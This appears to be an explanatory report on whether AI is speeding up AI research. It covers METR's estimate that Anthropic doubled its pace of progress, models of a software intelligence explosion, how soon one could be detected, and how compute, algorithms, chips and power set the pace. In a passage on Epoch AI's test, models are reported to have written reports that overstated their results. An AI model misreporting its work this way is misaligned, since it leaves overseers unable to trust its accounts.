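The capability figure comes from the recent growth of METR's time horizons. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. The figure probably overstates capability. If each doubling automated 60 percent of the remaining research work, the rise in the horizon from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 would have automated around nine-tenths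 of it in ten months. METR's tasks, none longer than 30 hours, are also poor evidence about research projects that last months.

Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only capability improved fast enough in 37 percent, only efficiency did in 7 percent, and neither did in the remaining 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. That result is more robust, though less so if the capability estimate is too high.

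The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli combined four estimates, ranging from 9 percent to more than threefold a year. The lowest counts only innovations that help equally at any scale of compute and excludes those that mainly help larger models. This matters because a software explosion happens on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson had already worried that earlier researchers found easy improvements at each new scale, and that these would run out once the scale stopped growing. If the 9 percent figure were right, efficiency returns would be about 0.1, and a software explosion would be ruled out.

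Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so it doesn't address the bottleneck objection. Including that compute would make an explosion less likely. The model also leaves out AI systems that choose research directions better than any human could, except as a gain in efficiency. Including them more fully could make an explosion more likely.

### Feedback through other technologies

These calculations hold hardware fixed, but better AI could also help design better chips, and the income it produces could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both effects in one model, where research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation based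 on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

A simplified example shows how AI doing 5 percent of chip research could make a difference. Suppose software has an r of 0.8, which is too low for an explosion on its own. For the chips that run AI, Forethought puts r at about 5, though it says this may be too high. If AI did all the research in both fields, the two returns would add up to 5.8, because better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour. Now suppose AI still does all the software research but only 5 percent of the chip research, so that doubling AI labour counts as a twentieth of a doubling in chip research input. Chips then contribute 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the total is 1.05, slightly above the threshold.

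That shortcut fails if the 95 percent of chip research that people still do becomes a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as the automated share of tasks grows fast enough, which is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability. The hardware loop is also slower than the software loop, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips the same day, while a better chip design adds no compute until factories make the chips and companies install them.

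## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at one company, Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. It also doesn't show whether the speed-up will keep growing, which an intelligence explosion would require.

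### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually deep access to a frontier company, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the researchers saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

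The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with that from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
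| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

If the main analysis is right, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in a single year. But the 95 percent interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changes its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The spacing of the index is therefore partly METR's choice, and some choices remove most of the acceleration.

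METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Anthropic's pace also almost doubled on the public ECI in late 2025, so the increase isn't limited to the company's private index.

A one-time jump in AI capabilities could look like a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's Mythos models were much stronger than its earlier ones, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with the same pace before and after it. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend, but there could still have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay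 (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and found that this matched the data quite well.

The newest score, from December, is for an internal Anthropic model. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that it has an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the public can use. At the recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, the internal model is about three months ahead.

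### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If that is right, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace from 1 to about 1.7 if the total rise was to 1.9, or to about 1.3 if the total rise was only to 1.4.

The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

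METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the pace first rose in late 2025. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation that the pace rose because Anthropic adopted reasoning training late. Nobody credited coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs by themselves) with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't yet good enough. For METR to be right, AI must have become the main cause during 2026, while the pace stayed high. That is possible, but the public can't read METR's reasons for believing it.

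Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers go faster. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

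Anthropic reports a similar speed-up, with its public risk report in August putting the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

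### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much more research the extra code could produce.

Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use when output depends on two inputs and having more of only one brings diminishing returns:

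research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. The other half went on thinking, writing and discussing results. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of

8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

The answer depends heavily on β, the share of time spent on coding. Output would have risen 1.9-fold if that share had been 30 percent and 4.3-fold if it had been 70 percent.

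It depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. Kwa checked this using σ, the elasticity of substitution from the previous section, but applied it to code and other work instead of labour and compute. Total code output rises eightfold in each row of the table.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
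| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When σ is low, extra code adds little without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To have produced eight times as much code in that time, they must have had an enormous coding speed-up from AI, which also leaves them a lot of time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the eightfold increase. These effects almost cancel, so the estimated overall speed-up in research depends little on σ.

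The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, ten programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per finished job when they could use AI. Dividing by the middle value, 1.83, reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output to about 2.1-fold. Researchers also write programs they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Kwa estimates roughly 2.5-fold for Anthropic's researchers, but notes that others at METR disagree.

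Even that does not make AI progress 2.5 times as fast, because research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, a 2.83-fold increase in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55), and doubling the speed would take a 3.5-fold increase.

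People's impressions of their own speed are a poor substitute for this kind of calculation. In the 2025 experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, a figure that METR treated as very loose evidence.

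### From a doubling to superintelligence in a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, reasoned in the opposite direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace of progress and asks how much AI must be helping researchers to produce it. Her answer is that they must be getting roughly ten times as much done. The argument has three steps:

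1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute, and AI has sped up only the methods. If each normally contributes half of all progress, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour gain has to be the square of the gain in methods, which makes it four to nine times.
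3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain has to be larger still. Cotra arrives at about ten.

She means that it is as if each researcher now had ten working days for every day that passes. This differs from having the output of a team of ten, because people in a team get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same definition in April and described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely at the time.

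A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with Kwa's figure of 2.5. If we apply Cotra's first two steps in reverse to Kwa's figure, methods improve √2.5 = 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast. Kwa was writing about the spring and counted only help with coding, so AI may have become much more useful by October. Otherwise, METR's doubling is too high or has other causes. Under Tadepalli's limit from the previous section, with his preferred value of σ, a tenfold gain would also require AI to already do at least 60 percent of research tasks, however cheap and fast it is.

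Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up researchers even more. She says the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether a speedup leads to a singularity, and how soon, depends on how it compounds. Suppose Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace. If the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old pace, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the singularity comes after a year. If each doubling requires two years' worth of progress, the singularity comes after two years. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before (two years' worth, then four, then eight), every doubling takes a full year and there is no singularity. METR's data contain only one change of pace, so they are compatible with all three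 scenarios.

The third step of Cotra's own argument gives a reason for doubt, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. METR's main analysis fits one straight line to the whole period since October 2025, even though the models inside Anthropic became much better during that time. Perhaps AI's growing help has only made up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, a software loop running on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than the usual threshold of 1. The estimate for language models is just short at 1.89, although its range is wide and companies are adding hardware quickly.

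Some recent gains would also be hard to repeat. According to dprkay, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most doubled their daily spending on it in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 each, and that spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. The share of training compute that companies use for reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again.

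*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports, however, that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for Cotra's extrapolation, but Anthropic unfortunately redacted the details. dprkay also suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. If so, the acceleration has already begun to compound, but the errors in the scores are large enough to produce that pattern by chance.

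### What AI agents can do on their own

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than such measures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

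OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

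A success rate near 50 percent on tasks of two to four hours is lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, already had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The two figures come from different companies and different kinds of task, so they aren't directly comparable. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, while a task inside a company often depends on a large body of existing code and on what colleagues want. The comparison suggests that benchmarks overstate how useful agents are for research. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they gave their agents harder work in October than in March, the agents improved by more than the doubling in the success rate shows.

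Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not been exposed to. Given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could invent one.

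In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Together, the two studies cover only one new method and two research questions, and their models are older than today's best. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, the failures agree with what METR heard at Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though staff saw signs that this could change soon.

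AI can speed up a company's research considerably even if people still choose the experiments. If agents can program an experiment in an hour instead of two days, researchers can test many more ideas. But the gain is limited as long as people do the choosing, because each person can judge only so many results in a day. For the acceleration to keep compounding, AI would also need to get better at choosing experiments, which is where it did worst in the tests.

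### How soon could anyone tell?

If the feedback loop is strong enough to cause an explosion, how long would an observer need to watch before they could distinguish it from steady exponential growth? Li and colleagues calculated this under assumptions that make the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer sees every improvement in AI software as it happens, knows how often improvements normally arrive, and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be.

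In their model, improvements arrive at random, like buses with no timetable. Under steady growth, the average wait stays the same. In an explosion, every improvement shortens the average wait for the next by a fixed percentage. An observer who accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either direction needs to see about

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements, where ℓ measures how much each one speeds up the arrival of the next (it is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate). Halving ℓ means waiting for about 1.6 times as many improvements.

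The table applies this to a loop with an r of about 1.4, in which software efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months. On average, the model reaches infinity after 17 to 19 months. The formula gives slightly low values for large improvements, so the first row uses the exact number.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
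| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
| 10% | About 30 | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| 1% | About 130 | 3.6-fold | 10 months |

If progress comes in a few large breakthroughs, even this ideal observer is sure of the explosion only when it is almost over. The observer has most of a year to react if progress comes in many small steps instead. Li and colleagues stress that these dates illustrate the model and do not forecast real AI development.

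Even knowing the rules exactly would not make the date predictable, because the waits between improvements are random. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the time left has a standard deviation of about 37 percent of its average, however close the explosion is. A government that needs 12 months to prepare its response and wants a 95 percent chance of being ready would have to start while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. In the example above, doublings take 4.5 months at the beginning, so even starting then would be too late for a 95 percent chance.

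Real observers have a harder task. If they don't know the normal rate of improvement, Li and colleagues expect them to need about 1.6 times as many observations, though they haven't proved it. If observers don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration would look just like steady growth. People outside the companies see only finished models, each of which combines many improvements and may have been in use inside the company for months.

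METR examined whether Anthropic's pace was higher after October 2025 than before, which is easier than finding out whether the pace is itself rising. That requires a longer or more detailed record. The companies have one because their researchers measure how much compute each new method saves. METR saw estimates of that kind at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other material.

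## How do compute and algorithms set the pace?

Epoch's linear trend has depended on exponentially growing inputs. The best ECI score rises about 14 points a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Developers have also kept finding methods that get more out of the same amount of compute. If either input grew more slowly, ECI progress would probably slow too, by an amount that depends on how much of the past progress came from each.

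### Scaling laws

A model's pretraining loss is high when it gives the correct next fragment of text a low probability. In 2020, Jared Kaplan (now Anthropic's chief science officer) and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Cutting the loss by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase in compute. AI researchers call such regularities scaling laws.

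The same pattern appears outside language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson and colleagues studied decades of computer chess, computer Go and weather prediction, and found that exponential growth in computing had brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Ho and colleagues measured the equivalent relationship for general capability. They plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute for three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained using the same methods. Converted to ECI points, the slopes imply that ten times the compute adds about 9 points on average, with a range of 7 to 11 across the generations. A hundred times the compute would therefore add about 18 points. A developer who relied on compute alone would have to multiply it by the same factor every year to keep gaining the same number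 of points.

### What happens if compute stops growing?

Better methods can take the place of extra compute, so forecasters often combine the two into effective compute and write

capability = a + b log₁₀(effective compute)

where b is the number of points that a tenfold increase brings. Assume that compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms become 6 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 30-fold, and capability rises by b × log₁₀(30) = 1.48b a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the gain would be b × log₁₀(6) = 0.78b. Capability would still rise in a straight line, at slightly more than half the old slope.

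We can replace the round figure of 5 with the 4.3 from Our World in Data. The 6 is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. With these inputs, capability rises by 1.41b a year, so b must be 9.9 to match the ECI's 14 points a year. This value of b is close to the 9 points from the Llama models.

The table shows the ECI points gained each year under three assumptions about compute. In the linear case, compute grows 4.3-fold in the first year, and developers then add as much compute every year as they added in the first.

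| Year | Compute grows 4.3-fold a year | Compute grows linearly | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

Linear growth in compute soon becomes hardly better than no growth. After ten years, developers would have 34 times their starting compute, compared with about two million times on the exponential path. But even the rate in the last column is faster than the 6 points a year of models without reasoning training, as long as algorithms keep improving sixfold a year when compute stands still.

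### How fast do algorithms improve?

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it by the compute it saves. If new methods reach the same capability as older ones with a sixth of the compute, they are six times as efficient.

Ho and colleagues used the slopes from the Llama models to estimate how much of each frontier model's score its training compute could explain. They attributed the rest to better methods. This remainder grew by about 0.3 units a year on their original scale, out of total growth of 0.55 units. Dividing 0.3 by the slope gives the sixfold figure. The uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mostly because the three Llama generations give different slopes. The shallowest slope, from Llama 3.1, implies about 20-fold a year, but Ho and colleagues trust this slope least because they cannot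 explain it.

The answer also depends on which models one compares. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they estimated ninefold progress a year. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly later developers match an earlier model with less compute, and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match with less compute, so the estimate is useful for judging how quickly imitators catch up but exaggerates how fast the best methods improve.

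The next table shows how much this disagreement matters. Each row assumes that compute has grown 4.3-fold a year, that the ECI has risen by 14 points, and that compute then stops growing.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | ECI points a year with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 9 percent (the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates) | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 7.7 |
| 9-fold | 8.4 |
| 16-fold | 9.2 |
| 60-fold | 10.3 |

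Because capability depends on the logarithm of efficiency, an efficiency gain of 60-fold rather than 6-fold adds less than 3 points a year. The low end matters far more, because if the 9 percent figure were right, a halt in compute growth would almost halt progress.

### Methods that work better at large scale

The 9 percent figure leaves out methods whose benefits grow with compute, including some of the most important ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was much better than the LSTM design it replaced in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows as developers scale up. So some of what looks like progress in methods may be a delayed effect of more compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of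 compute at every scale, but did not have enough data to test this.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the resulting error is small. He works through an example with invented numbers:

1. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model, using new methods, with 3 × 10²⁵.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient.
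3. The company then tests the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, so at fixed compute the gain is 2.5-fold.

The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two models. Someone who judged a 2020 method by its benefits in 2025, after compute had grown a thousandfold, would make a much bigger mistake. Davidson guesses that companies compare models a few months apart.

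Even so, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, and it would lower r, the returns to research, by the same proportion. An r of 1.2 would become 0.9, and the software loop would slow down instead of accelerating. Many estimates of r are near 1, so a correction of that size could determine which of the two happens. Davidson asks companies to publish the fixed-compute comparison, which they could do fairly cheaply because it needs only models of last year's size.

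### Anthropic's figures on training compute

Outsiders had to guess how much compute the newest models used until December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) published several of Anthropic's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to algorithms, which have improved so quickly that they are now the main source of growth in capability. Kaplan thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

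For comparison, the highest estimate in Our World in Data's chart is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This outside estimate could be too high, as most guesses about Claude were. About half of the notable models in the data have no estimate.

A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's wording, "most", would allow the Mythos and Fable models to have exceeded the limit. Ryan Greenblatt had guessed about 10²⁷ for Mythos, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. The commenter thinks the models below the limit probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

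If so, we can roughly check the sixfold estimate. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and it scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155 in February 2026 with at most five times as much compute. At 9 points per factor of ten, the extra compute explains about 6 of the 29 points. Better methods would have to explain the other 23, which would take about a 300-fold gain in efficiency, or sevenfold a year. This agrees well with Ho and colleagues' estimate, given how uncertain all these numbers are.

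By the same calculation, algorithms account for nearly 80 percent of the progress, compared with 54 percent in Ho and colleagues' analysis. The two results are compatible because a company that increases its training compute slowly will get a larger share of its progress from algorithms, even if its algorithms improve no faster than anyone else's.

Some of the missing compute may also have gone into other steps. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), or on text that other models generated for training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and newer steps can take a lot of compute that existing rules often don't count. Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. If that figure leaves out the compute used to produce the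 training data, the efficiency gain is smaller than it looks.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Kaplan's post was a response to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track progress by perplexity, which is the pretraining loss in another form. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text.

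Pachocki's data contain a much sharper break than any in the ECI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the loss of OpenAI's models and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's capability scores have not sped up nearly as much. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the figures may reflect programming more than other skills.

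Capability can also rise while loss stays flat. The table lists the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's AECI, using data that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher because OpenAI gave them far more reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss, 0.279, but their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5.

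A scaling law for pretraining therefore predicts only part of progress. Someone using it in mid-2024 to forecast the next year would have expected slow gains from ever larger models and missed the fastest improvement in the ECI up to that time. Gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning can also add up. The loss of Anthropic's models has started falling again, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for its strongest internal model, and the company can still apply reinforcement learning on top.

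### Algorithmic progress needs compute too

The fixed-compute column in the earlier table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without new chips. That is doubtful, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which require compute. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the progress, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic needs it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, even if each final training run is fairly small.

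*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. In this model, software alone cannot produce a singularity, because algorithms cannot keep improving without more compute. Suppose that when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows by the same percentage. If compute then grew linearly, the yearly gain on the ECI would be 5.5 points in the second year, 2.0 in the fifth and 1.0 in the tenth, compared with 10.2, 8.6 and 8.2 if algorithms kept their pace. Progress would stop if compute stayed fixed.

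That is an extreme case, because researchers would not stop having ideas the day the last chip arrived. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, written out in full, lies between the extremes:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and labour stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2.5^0.45 = 1.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Growing compute may have been one of the main reasons algorithms improved at a steady rate in the past. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could make up for it only if labour can replace compute in research. How easily it can, measured by the elasticity of substitution, is unsettled.

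Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula to question METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it only 1.5-fold. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below 50 percent once we count the extra compute. This kind of speed-up is real, but the company can repeat it only by buying more chips.

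Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that progress may accelerate as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Those runs use only part of a company's compute, so he and Tadepalli could both be right.

### How many chips can companies get?

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute has grown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A company can increase its training compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, using more of its own chips for a single training run, or making the run longer.

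Leading AI developers could still take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's compute grew 4.3-fold a year, in line with the trend for training, while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share would grow 1.7-fold a year. Starting from 12.5 percent, it would reach 100 percent in late 2029. OpenAI would hit a limit sooner than that, because its rivals and other users also want chips.

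Progress would slow but continue beyond that limit. If growth in training compute slowed from 4.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the ECI would gain about 12 points a year instead of 14, or about 9 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. A shortage of chips at the current rate of production would change the pace of progress less than the doubling in 2024 did.

Todd wrote in the spring of 2026 that the price of compute had risen by 30 percent in four months, after historically falling by about 30 percent a year. He expects it to go much higher if AI workers become as useful as people in office jobs. He estimated that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that rented for about $2 an hour, could run ten workers at the level of GPT-5, while an American office worker costs about $50 an hour. High prices would encourage manufacturers to build more chips, but would make every experiment more expensive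 in the meantime.

### How long could power and money last?

A rough calculation shows when electricity and money would become serious limits. It starts from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year and that training lasts 100 days. It also assumes that an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, rents for $2 an hour and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that the price and energy of each operation fall by 30 percent a year, as prices used to.

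| September | Operations | Cost of the training run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | 0.4 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | $4 billion | 1.1 gigawatts |
| 2029 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | $36 billion | 10 gigawatts |
| 2031 | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | $320 billion | 94 gigawatts |

The run in 2029 would need about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. The one in 2031 would need roughly a fifth of average US electricity use today, and developers would have to build the power plants, grid connections and data centres for it within five years. By 2036, a single run would cost about $80 trillion, or around two-thirds of the world's current annual output.

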